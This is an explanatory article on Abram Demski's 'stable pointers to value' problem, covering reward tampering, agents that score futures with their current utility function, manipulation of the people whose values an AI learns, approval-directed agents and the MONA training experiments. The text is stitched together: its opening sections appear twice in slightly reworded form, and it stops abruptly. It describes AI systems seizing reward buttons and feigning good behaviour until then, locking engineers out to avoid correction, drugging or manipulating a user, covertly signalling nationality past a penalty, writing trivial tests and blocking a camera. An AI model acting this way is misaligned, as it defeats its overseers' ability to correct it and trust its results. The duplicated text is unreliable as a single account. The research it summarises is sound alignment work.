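# Stable pointers to value: Abram Demski's problem of making an AI's goal refer to what people actually value

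## Why reward maximizers tamper with their reward, and the design that removes the motive

A stable pointer to value is a way to make an AI system's goal refer to what people value when nobody can write those values down. It must do this without rewarding the system for altering whatever it learns those values from. The phrase comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want.

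Suppose a company builds a parcel-sorting robot with a small computer that watches the conveyor belt and prints a score of ten points for a day of correct sorting. The engineers want sorted parcels, but they program the robot to make the printed score as large as possible. If the robot understands little about its surroundings, it will sort parcels, because it knows no other way to raise the score. But the computer runs ordinary software, so a robot with a better understanding could edit that software to print a hundred without sorting any parcels.

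Abram Demski wrote about this kind of failure in three blog posts titled "Stable Pointers to Value" while he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. The posts appeared in 2017, February 2018 and July 2018, and the first grew out of a conversation with his colleague Scott Garrabrant. Demski and Garrabrant also covered the problem in a section of *Embedded Agency* (2019), their survey of how theories of rational action fail when the agent is part of the world it acts on.

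In programming, a pointer holds the memory address of a value, and a program follows the pointer to get the value. If something overwrites the memory at that address, the same pointer leads to the new contents. A goal such as "whatever these people value" works the same way. The designers cannot supply the values, only directions for finding them, and they need an agent that follows the directions and gains nothing by overwriting what they lead to.

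### The reward button

The clearest example of the failure involves AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward maximizer, which no computer could run. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing those observations and rewards, and discards the ones that contradict its experience so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest weighted total of future reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment.

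This definition doesn't mention a task, so the task has to be specified through the reward. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like, hoping it will use its intelligence to work out what they like. AIXI may well work that out, but it is rewarded whoever presses the button, and it can get more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing the programmers. Although AIXI is outside its environment and never has to think about its own workings, the button is inside the environment, where AIXI's actions can affect it.

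This is wireheading, which means getting a high score by taking control of its source instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. Machine-learning researchers usually call it reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) lists real cases, including a 1954 experiment on rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center. The rats pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep.

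Good behavior during testing is weak evidence that an agent has no motive to tamper with its reward. An agent that foresees a chance to take the button later has a reason to do what its programmers want until then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this scenario a treacherous turn.

### Scoring futures with the present function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, set out an alternative and credited it to Nick Hay. An observation-utility agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events, and it applies that rule itself to every future it imagines. It makes no forecast of what a scoring device will later print. Dewey also gave a version for the case where the designers do not know the right utility function and the agent has to learn it. In slightly simplified notation, each agent picks the action *a* that makes the following quantity largest:

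| Agent | Quantity it maximizes |
| --- | --- |
| Reward maximizer | $\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,[r_1(h) + \dots + r_m(h)]$ |
| Observation-utility agent | $\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,U(h)$ |
| Value learner | $\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$ |

Here *h* is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes from the first step to the last, *m*. *P(h | a)* is the probability the agent gives to that history if it takes action *a*, given what it has seen so far. *r<sub>t</sub>(h)* is the reward at step *t* of that history. In the second row, *U* is the agent's current utility function. In the third row, *U* stands for each candidate utility function in turn, and *P(U | h)* is the probability that the candidate is the right one, given all the evidence in *h*.

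In the parcel robot example, the box will print 10 if the robot sorts parcels, and 100 if the robot edits the box and leaves the parcels unsorted. A reward maximizer compares these two forecasts and edits the box. An observation-utility agent scores both futures with the current scoring rule, which awards points for sorted parcels. A day of sorting scores 10, and a day of editing the box scores about 0 because no parcels get sorted. The agent may know that the box would print 100, but it doesn't count that number in the score, so it sorts parcels.

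The value learner behaves the same way when its goal is less certain. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting the parcels sorted by size and 0.3 to the owner wanting them sorted by destination, and the right method scores 10 points while the wrong one scores none. Sorting by size straight away has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and sorting by destination has an expected score of 3. Asking the owner first loses one point to the delay but reveals the right method, so the agent can count on 9. Editing the box scores about 0 under both candidates. The agent therefore asks and then sorts. It can still find out what people want, which was the appeal of the reward button, but it no longer has a reason to seize the button.

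As Demski and Garrabrant observe, the agent can approximate *U* better over time, but its designers can no longer treat *U* as a black box. They have to write down the starting list of candidates for *U* and the rule by which evidence favors one over another.

### Use and mention

Demski's diagnosis in the first post draws on the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. The sentence "Paris is large" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. On this account, the reward maximizer maximizes "the function in the utility module", in quotation marks, because its goal is a description that fits whatever function is in the module when the score is computed. If the function is replaced, the description fits the new one. The observation-utility agent maximizes the function itself, without the quotation marks. It applies the function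 that is in the module now, and a later replacement doesn't change which function it is applying now.

I think this explains the repair well and the wider problem less well. Demski and Garrabrant themselves say in a footnote that the analysis "doesn't obviously point toward a way to address the problem".

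## Why reward maximizers tamper with their reward, and the design that removes the motive

A stable pointer to value makes an AI system's goal refer to what people value. Nobody can write those values down, so the system has to learn them, and the pointer is stable if the system isn't rewarded for altering what it learns from. The phrase comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want.

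Suppose a company builds a robot to sort parcels and fits it with a scoring box, a small computer that monitors the conveyor belt and prints ten points for a day of correct sorting. The engineers want sorted parcels, but they program the robot to make the printed number as large as possible. If the robot understands little about its surroundings, it will sort parcels because it knows no other way to raise the number. But if it understands that the box runs ordinary software, it can edit that software to print a hundred and leave the parcels unsorted.

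Abram Demski wrote about this kind of failure in three blog posts titled "Stable Pointers to Value" while he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. The first, from 2017, grew out of a conversation with his colleague Scott Garrabrant, and the other two followed in February and July 2018. Demski and Garrabrant also covered the problem in a section of *Embedded Agency* (2019), their survey of how theories of rational action fail when the agent is part of the world it acts on.

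In programming, a pointer holds the memory address of a piece of data, and a program follows the pointer to get the data. If something overwrites the data at that address, the same pointer leads to the new contents. A goal such as "whatever these people value" works in the same way. The designers cannot supply the values themselves, so they give the agent directions for finding them. They need an agent that follows those directions and gains nothing by changing what the people value.

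### The reward button

The clearest case of the failure involves AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward maximizer, which no computer could run. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing those observations and rewards, and rules out those that contradict its experience so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted total of future reward.

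This definition doesn't mention a task, so the reward has to specify one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like, hoping it will use its intelligence to work out what they like. AIXI may well do so, but it gets the reward whoever presses the button, and it can get more by seizing the button than by pleasing the programmers. AIXI's actions can reach the button because the button is part of the environment, even though AIXI itself is not.

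This is called wireheading, which means getting a high score by taking control of the source of the score instead of doing what the designers meant the score to measure. Machine-learning researchers usually call it reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) lists several real cases. In a 1954 experiment, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep.

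Good behavior during testing is weak evidence that an agent lacks the motive. An agent that expects a chance to take the button later has a reason to act as its programmers wish until then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this scenario a treacherous turn.

### Scoring futures with the present function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, set out an alternative and credited it to Nick Hay. An observation-utility agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events, and it applies that rule itself to every future it imagines. It makes no forecast of what a scoring device will later print. Dewey also gave a version for the case where the designers do not know the right utility function and the agent has to learn it. In simplified notation, each agent picks the action $a$ that makes the following quantity largest:

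| Agent | Quantity it maximizes |
| --- | --- |
| Reward maximizer | $\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,[r_1(h) + \dots + r_m(h)]$ |
| Observation-utility agent | $\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,U(h)$ |
| Value learner | $\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$ |

Here $h$ is one possible history of everything the agent does and observes, from the first step to the last, $m$. $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to that history if it takes action $a$, given what it has seen so far. $r_t(h)$ is the reward at step $t$ of that history. In the second row, $U$ is the agent's current utility function. In the third row, $U$ ranges over candidate utility functions, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that candidate $U$ is the right one, given the evidence in $h$.

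In the parcel robot example, sorting leads to a future in which the box prints 10, while editing the box leads to one in which it prints 100 and the parcels stay unsorted. A reward maximizer predicts both printouts and edits the box because 100 is higher. An observation-utility agent instead scores both futures with the current scoring rule. That rule gives 10 to a day of sorting and about 0 to a day of editing the box, because it awards points for sorted parcels and the second future contains none. The agent may know that the edited box would print 100, but it doesn't use that number to choose, so it sorts parcels.

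The value learner reaches the same result with a less certain goal. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting the parcels sorted by size and 0.3 to the owner wanting them sorted by destination, with 10 points for the right method and none for the wrong one. Sorting by size immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and sorting by destination is worth 3. Asking the owner first loses one point to the delay but reveals the right method, so it is worth 9. Editing the box is worth about 0 whichever method the owner wants. The agent therefore asks and then sorts. It has no reason to seize anything, and it can still learn what people want, which was the whole appeal of the reward button.

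This design takes more work to build. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the agent can improve its approximation of $U$ over time, but its designers can no longer treat $U$ as a black box. They have to specify the candidates for $U$ that the agent starts from and how evidence bears on them.

### Use and mention

Demski's diagnosis in the first post draws on the distinction in philosophy of language between using a word and mentioning it. The sentence "Paris is large" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word. On this account, the reward maximizer maximizes "the function in the utility module", in quotation marks, because its goal is a description that fits whatever function is in the module when the score comes out. The observation-utility agent maximizes the function in the utility module, without the quotation marks. It applies the function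 it has now, so swapping that function later doesn't change the scores it is currently computing.

The distinction is more useful for explaining the repair than for extending it. In a footnote to their survey, Demski and Garrabrant grant that the analysis "doesn't obviously point toward a way to address the problem" in general. An agent can use a function only if someone has given it that function, and nobody can give it one for human values. The goal still has to contain a description such as "what these people want", and something other than their values can come to fit that description.

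### Why punishing tampering does not work

A more obvious remedy is to keep the reward maximizer and punish it for tampering. The engineers could program the scoring box to print −1,000 whenever the robot opens its case. The robot then has a reason to look for a route that leaves the case shut, perhaps through the network connection, and if the engineers penalize that too, to look for a third. The penalty is also just another number the box prints, so a robot that gains control of the box controls the penalty as well. Demski and Garrabrant consider a box that is itself an intelligent agent and defends itself with punishments. They conclude that a reward maximizer that understands its situation will still have a motive to take over.

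In the second post, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski argues that the designers would have to know in advance every act that needs punishing. They cannot, because the agent keeps getting smarter while the reward circuit stays the same. If people operate the button, they have to recognize every attempt to tamper with the hardware or manipulate them. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a plain-language account of their work, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say they do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to keep up with ever more capable agents, which may find ways around most defenses.

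Dewey's redesign needs no list of forbidden acts, because the agent scores every plan by its present scoring rule, and any plan to hack the box scores poorly, even one that no engineer has thought of. Demski calls the motive this removes the "easy problem" of wireheading, and uses "hard problem" for an agent's motive to manipulate the human whose judgment defines its goal.

A theorem supports the claim that punishment is unnecessary, at least for agents that might rewrite themselves. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that can replace its own utility function at any step. Their example is a chess program with a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility function to "return 1" by typing a certain command in place of a move. If the agent judges each future by whatever utility function it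 will have by then, typing the command is optimal, because it then earns the maximum of 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later steps count. After that, the agent only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

If the agent instead judges the future by its present function, and correctly predicts how its altered self would play, it doesn't use the command, because a program that rates every position as equally good will win fewer games. The theorem shows that no optimal strategy for such an agent makes a harmful change. The agent can still make improvements such as faster code, which a blanket penalty on self-modification would rule out.

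### Current-RF optimization

The 2019 paper by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, all then at DeepMind, carries the idea over to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. They call it current-RF optimization, with RF for reward function, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Write $S_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ for the settings of the reward function installed at that time, and $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ for the resulting reward. A standard agent planning at time $k$ maximizes

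$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

and its actions can affect both the states and the settings. A current-RF agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Only one subscript differs, but $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent acts at time $k$, so the agent can raise the total only by changing the states of the world, as the designers intended. To build such an agent, engineers have to let it query the reward function directly so that it can score imagined futures. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter think this change would be fairly easy for most systems that plan with a model of the world, and harder for systems that learn without one.

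The design was also tested in a small gridworld, where the agent's task was to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent could also push a word that changed the reward from diamonds to rocks, which were more plentiful. The standard agent soon learned to push the word and gather rocks, and it collected more reward than the current-RF agent. The current-RF agent left the word alone and was much better at collecting diamonds. A toy grid is weak evidence about capable systems, but the result shows that ranking the two agents by reward collected can put them in the wrong order.

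### What happens when people want to change the goal

A current-RF agent consults its reward function at every step, unlike an agent with one permanent utility function. If somebody installs a new function at noon, the agent pursues the new goal from then on. Everitt and his coauthors call this time-inconsistency. An agent can handle it in two ways when it plans.

Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 points for a full day of sorting, and its engineers plan to come at noon and install a function that rewards sweeping the floor. The robot could lock the door, but doing so would take enough time to lose it one point. A robot that foresees the effect of the change will lock the door, because by its present function it would get 9 points that way and only 5 if it let the engineers in and spent the afternoon sweeping. Everitt and colleagues call agents like this TI-considering, and they prove that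 under certain assumptions the only motive such an agent can have concerning its reward function is to preserve it. The same foresight that keeps the chess program from using the "return 1" command would also lead it to resist its designers when they try to correct a mistake in its reward function.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will keep pursuing its current goal even if someone installs a different one. The robot assumes it will go on sorting all afternoon if it lets the engineers in, so it values letting them in at 10 and locking the door at 9. It lets them in, and in the afternoon it sweeps instead. The robot is correctable because it wrongly assumed it would keep sorting.

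The paper compares the designs in another version of the grid, where the reward function initially rewards rocks, though the user wants diamonds. Stepping on the user's square corrects the reward function, and the agent can also change the settings itself.

| Agent | What it does in the grid |
| --- | --- |
| Standard reward maximizer | Sets the function to pay for both, then gathers rocks and diamonds |
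| TI-considering current-RF agent | Avoids the user and the settings, and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring current-RF agent | Does not avoid the user, accepts the correction, and gathers diamonds |

The TI-ignoring design has a drawback, which is that an agent with no motive to resist correction also has no motive to guard against accidents. In their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues found that an agent which ignores the effects of self-modification is indifferent to it, and may wreck its own program because nothing in its calculation counts against doing so. According to the 2019 paper, the choice of design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. With some common learning algorithms, developers may end up with one design or the other without deciding to. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, which estimates the value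 of acting as well as possible from each point on, may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some variants of SARSA, which estimates the value of how the agent actually behaves, may be TI-considering.

The proofs also rest on assumptions that can fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may have a reason to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Another assumption, for the TI-considering agent, is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. If it does, the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

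The observation-utility design also doesn't supply a good utility function. An agent with a bad $U$ will pursue that bad $U$. It may instead leave $U$ unchanged and feed it false observations, as the chess program would if it altered the display of the board. The analysis concerns agents that plan to maximize a score, and systems trained with rewards may or may not be such agents.

Dewey's value learner handles the noon visit better than either kind of current-RF agent. Its goal is to satisfy whichever candidate is right, so it can treat the engineers' new instructions as evidence of which one that is, and it has a reason to seek them out. In the grid, Everitt and colleagues find that such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can, provided it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. That knowledge depends heavily on $P(U \mid h)$. The agent never observes the true utility of anything,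 so it cannot learn from experience how far to trust a piece of evidence, and the designers have to tell it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative. Most of the evidence will also come from people, and a capable agent can influence what people say and want.

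## When the values sit in a human who can be manipulated

The parcel robot's engineers could write a scoring rule for sorted parcels, but an agent that serves human values has to learn them from people, and it can also change those people. Demski's hard problem of wireheading is how to make an agent want to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to make that person easier to satisfy. Demski's *The Pointers Problem* (2021) distinguishes this from the easy problem, where the AI might wirehead itself rather than us.

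### The drug

Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Suppose an AI works for Ruth, who wants to finish a novel and stay close to her friends. The AI can satisfy these wishes to at most 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It could instead slip her the drug and keep her supplied.

If the AI is a value learner like Dewey's, it weights each candidate utility function by $P(U \mid h)$, and the history $h$ includes whatever Ruth says after taking the drug. Its choice depends on how those statements affect $P(U \mid h)$.

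| How $P(U \mid h)$ treats what Ruth says on the drug | Score for helping her | Score for drugging her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It takes her at her word | 0.6 | 1 |
| It gives her words no weight | 0.6 | 0 |

In the first row, Ruth says she wants only the drug, and she has all she wants of it, so the AI scores that future at 1 and drugs her. In the second row, the AI still believes she wants to finish the novel. She would abandon it if drugged, so drugging her scores 0 and the AI helps her instead. A rule between these extremes might assign probability $q$ to the drugged Ruth being right about her values. Drugging her then scores $q$, and the AI does it whenever $q$ is above 0.6. If her real wishes were so hard to satisfy that helping her scored only 0.1, a $q$ of 0.2 would be enough for the AI to drug her.

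The repair for the easy problem doesn't help here, because the AI never tampers with its own scoring rule. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* gives a quick test for designs with this fault, which is whether the AI would raise its expected score by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Even an AI that only flags handwritten 9s can fail this test if people supply the updates to its goal and it judges actions by the goal it will have later.

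Dewey noted that an agent cannot deliberately make one utility function more probable if its probabilities are well-behaved. One way to write this condition is that, for every action $a$ and every candidate $U$,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,P(U \mid h) = P(U).$$

The parcel robot meets the condition when it asks its owner a question. It starts with a probability of 0.7 that the owner wants the parcels sorted by size. The answer will move that to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 with probability 0.3, so the expected value is still 0.7. Drugging Ruth breaks the condition if the AI takes her at her word, because the probability that she values only the drug is then certain to rise from about 0 to 1. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent already has values while it learns new ones, and that these can give it a motive to manipulate the learning. He reports a full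 solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warns that this class of agents may be too narrow.

The condition constrains $P$ but doesn't explain how to infer what a person values. Suppose the AI can predict that either a month of honest conversation or a month of propaganda would persuade Ruth to give up meat, and that she would say the same things afterwards in both cases. If the conversation is a fair way to learn what she values and the propaganda is not, the AI should already give weight to the view she would reach through the conversation, but ignore what she says after the propaganda. Someone therefore has to specify which ways of changing a person's mind are fair, and nobody knows how to do that in general. Throwing out every statement that the AI influenced would also throw out the answers to its questions. A list of forbidden influences would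 have gaps, just as a list of punishable ways to tamper with a scoring box would.

Demski and Garrabrant connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that normally tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it under hard optimization. An assistant's ordinary actions are mostly good for Ruth when they leave her saying she is satisfied. But many of the few actions that score highest on her reported satisfaction may be manipulation, so tests on ordinary actions could miss the problem.

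### An agent inside its own utility function

The agent can have the same motive even when no human is within its reach. Demski's first post describes an AI whose goal is to carry out the decisions of an imaginary society whose members can debate every question under ideal conditions. This standard, called coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they were smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together.

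The AI cannot simulate such a society, so it has to reason about what the society would decide. It faces logical uncertainty, because the definition already determines the answer but the AI lacks the computing power to work it out. Similarly, a person can know exactly what "the trillionth digit of pi" means without knowing the digit. An observation-utility agent is supposed to apply its utility function to each plan, but this agent can only estimate the result.

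Suppose the AI works out that the ideal society would realize it is a thought experiment whose decisions will guide the real world. To predict the effects of those decisions, the society simulates the real world, including an exact copy of the AI. The copy runs the same program on the same inputs, so it does whatever the AI does. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and control the society's deliberations. If the AI decides to seize control, so does the copy. The copy then makes the society declare that something trivial is best, which gives the real AI a goal it can satisfy completely. An AI that simply looks for the highest score will do this, much as a reward maximizer edits its reward box.

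Demski's proposed remedy is for the AI to ignore its influence on the definition of its goal and count only its effects on the real world. Let $V_U(a)$ be the expected score of action $a$ according to $U$. The AI in the example maximizes

$$\sum_U P(U \mid a)\,V_U(a),$$

and it can raise this sum with an action that makes an undemanding $U$ more probable. With the remedy, it maximizes

$$\sum_U P(U)\,V_U(a),$$

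where the probabilities no longer depend on the action. The ideal society can then build as many copies of the AI as it likes.

Causal decision theory leads to the same choice, because an agent that follows it weighs only what its action causes. The AI's decision matches the copy's because both come from the same computation, not because one causes the other, so the agent treats the society's verdict as fixed. The resemblance is a little uncomfortable, because an agent following this theory would also betray its exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, though both would do better by cooperating. Many researchers in this area reject the theory for that reason.

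The remedy also resembles Stuart Armstrong's indifference methods, which adjust an agent's calculations so that it gains nothing by making a particular event more or less likely. In one version, when someone presses the agent's off switch, the agent receives exactly as much utility as it loses from the interruption. In Demski's case, the AI is indifferent to what the society decides.

Demski links the idea to corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown from the people responsible for it. When people correct an AI, they change what it takes its goal to be. An AI that gives no weight to its influence over such changes has no reason to block a correction or to provoke one it would prefer. Demski also thinks the picture is probably wrong somehow. The TI-ignoring robot, which let its engineers in because it planned as though its goal would stay the same, suggests one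 weakness. An AI that ignores its effect on the deliberation also has no reason to protect the deliberation from accidents.

### Serving the person as she is now

In the 2021 post, Demski considers a simpler proposal, that the AI help only the present human. It would serve Ruth as she is now or, since light takes time to reach its camera, as she was a moment ago. Nothing the AI does next can change what she wanted then. The AI would judge the drug by what she wants before taking it, and would reject it.

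If an AI serves whatever a person wants at the moment, its goal is inconsistent over time. On Sunday night Ruth asks the AI to get her out of bed at six to write, whatever she says in the morning. At six she tells it to leave her alone, so it drops Sunday's goal. Demski points out that the AI is only as inconsistent as she is, and that nothing can be fully aligned with a person who is not fully aligned with herself.

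The designers could instead define the AI's goal as the values Ruth has on the day she turns it on. That would be more stable but less corrigible. If her values changed later, the AI might serve her old ones by manipulating her or preventing her from shutting it down. If it worked correctly, it would do this only when the earlier Ruth would have approved, but the later Ruth might still object.

Serving the present human also requires that the AI be unable to affect the past. With a time machine, it could change Ruth before the moment it reads her wishes. Demski is willing to assume that time travel is impossible if a safety argument depends on it. He uses this case and the copy in the ideal society to introduce the "very hard problem" of wireheading, in which the designers must assume that manipulation will be possible whatever they do. He doubts that a perfect solution exists, but thinks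 there ought to be a principled account of what it means to be aligned with someone you could manipulate, without manipulating them.

A commenter on the post disputed the time-travel case, arguing that if the AI keeps Ruth's wishes in its record of the present and forecasts consequences with a separate model, a forecast that includes a trip to the past does not change the recorded wishes. The commenter admitted that it is unclear what such a model would predict about time travel.

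### Deleting the paths of influence

Armstrong's proposal is probably the best Demski has seen for the very hard problem. Before making a decision, the AI removes from its world model every causal path by which it could manipulate people. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes something similar, a model that leaves out the AI's influence on updates to its values. According to that post, the model can be wrong as long as it exists.

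Demski has three objections. First, he doesn't know how the AI would tell manipulative paths from harmless ones, which is the earlier question about conversation and propaganda. Second, the results would depend heavily on the AI's starting assumptions. Third, in the extreme case, people adopt whatever values the AI suggests. Once it deletes the effect of its suggestions, the "human values" it serves are a mixture of everything it might have told people to value, weighted by how likely it thought it was to make each suggestion.

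His third objection is that plans based on a false model can fail. Sally built the AI, and it must not manipulate her. She is in a room with Ben, who is just as easy to persuade, and they both hear everything the AI says. The AI's model treats Sally as immune to persuasion, so the AI might try to talk Ben into leaving, expecting Sally to stay and run a machine, only for both to leave. The false model removes the AI's motive to manipulate Sally, but the AI can still manipulate her by accident.

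### Approval-directed agents

*Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a different approach, the approval-directed agent, which was proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano. It parallels the observation-utility design, but relies on a person's present judgment instead of the agent's present utility function. The agent chooses each action by whether the person would approve of it now, and doesn't plan to get as much approval as possible over time. Ruth would be delighted with the drug tomorrow, but today she would not approve of the AI putting it in her coffee, so the AI doesn't do it.

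The agent needs a learned model of the person's judgment, and Demski finds it unclear why anyone should trust that model. He also worries that the agent has to compete with systems that plan ahead, which have an obvious advantage.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, describes two problems with relying on human supervisors to judge an AI's plans. The first is scale. One person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and AI systems doing a useful amount of work might need billions or trillions of evaluations, framed in concepts that people may not share. No staff of human supervisors could keep up, so a learned substitute has to do the judging, and it may judge differently from the people it imitates. The second problem is that the substitute limits the AI to what the supervisor understands. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing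 nanotechnology and deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means, so an imitation of the supervisor cannot judge the plan.

Christiano's answer was iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" in Byrnes's title), a family of methods in which each new AI learns to imitate a person working with copies of the previous one. Byrnes doesn't expect these methods to work well, but he thinks approval direction may be worth saving, based on human psychology.

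Byrnes describes a man named Alex who takes pride in being honest, partly because he admires someone named Hugh who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines while considering it is appalled, so the plan feels bad and Alex is inclined to drop it. Byrnes attributes the good feeling of pride to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. In his account, the imagined Hugh has the same role in Alex's thinking as the learned model of the supervisor would have in an approval-directed agent. He takes this as evidence that the design is compatible with powerful general intelligence.

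I think the example is better evidence that such a motive can exist than that it is reliable. Byrnes notes that Alex may still trick Hugh if other considerations outweigh his pride. Alex also acts on his belief about Hugh's standards, which may be mistaken, so Demski's worry about the learned model applies to people too. Byrnes asks whether the analogy solves either of the two problems and answers, "I don't know!" In a comment on his earlier post, *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he wrote of "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI", though he had no proof that it could not.

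A commenter on the 2026 post asked how anyone could ground imagined approval, since no feedback loop corrects it if it drifts from what is actually good. The commenter also argued that if people also struggle to act on plans that their admired judges could not evaluate, humans are not proof that the competition problem can be solved. Byrnes replied that he was trying to understand how brains produce this kind of motive, not offering a plan, and that an engineered version might look quite different.

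### Testing short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a version of Christiano's idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximizes

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\text{later rewards}],$$

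so an agent can learn to set up a payoff many steps ahead, including one that its designers would not want. MONA favors the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn behavior that pays off in the long run, but only where the overseer can see the point of each step.

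The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for each step. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for making the tests correct but not for making them thorough. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the full problem. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

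In another setting, the model summarized a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model scored almost perfectly and almost never triggered the penalty, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. For two applicants with identical finances, it described the Welsh one favorably and the English one with more doubt. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70 percent, and the switch did not affect its score.

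The last setting was a small grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long planning horizon used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The protection works only if approval is not based on outcomes. One version of the loan task based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned.

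MONA removes the motive to manipulate people now for approval later, but Farquhar and colleagues show in a theorem about the agent's incentives that it leaves the motive to win approval for the current step by deceiving the overseer. An AI trained this way gains nothing from Ruth's future delight with the drug, but it could gain from persuading her today that the drug is a vitamin. MONA also can't prevent other single-step cheating, such as writing code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. The researchers argue that people can catch such tricks more easily if developers keep each step small enough to evaluate. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that the method comes with no guarantees. Each step toward a disaster might look good to the overseer, or an agent with goals of its own might take one step that commits its later selves to those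 goals.

The paper partly concedes Demski's point about competition. A MONA agent could exceed human ability, for instance by working faster and on a larger scale, but it would rarely learn a good strategy that its overseer could not foresee. The researchers' example of such a strategy is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. They did not recommend the method for early-2025 systems and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

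There is less evidence on whether a learned model of approval can be trusted. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid with the camera. In the original team's released data for agents with neural networks, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced that MONA agent's exact source of approval with simple classifiers that learned from examples which actions to approve. The best agent trained this way still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

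## Goals about the world rather than about observations or labels

Ruth wants a finished novel, and the parcel robot's engineers want sorted parcels. These are environmental goals, meaning goals about the state of the world rather than about sensor readings, but an AI has only its sensor readings to go on. *Environmental goals*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives an example in which the designers want one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed and a reward signal from a person pressing a button, and it could get the right picture and the right signal without any apricot.

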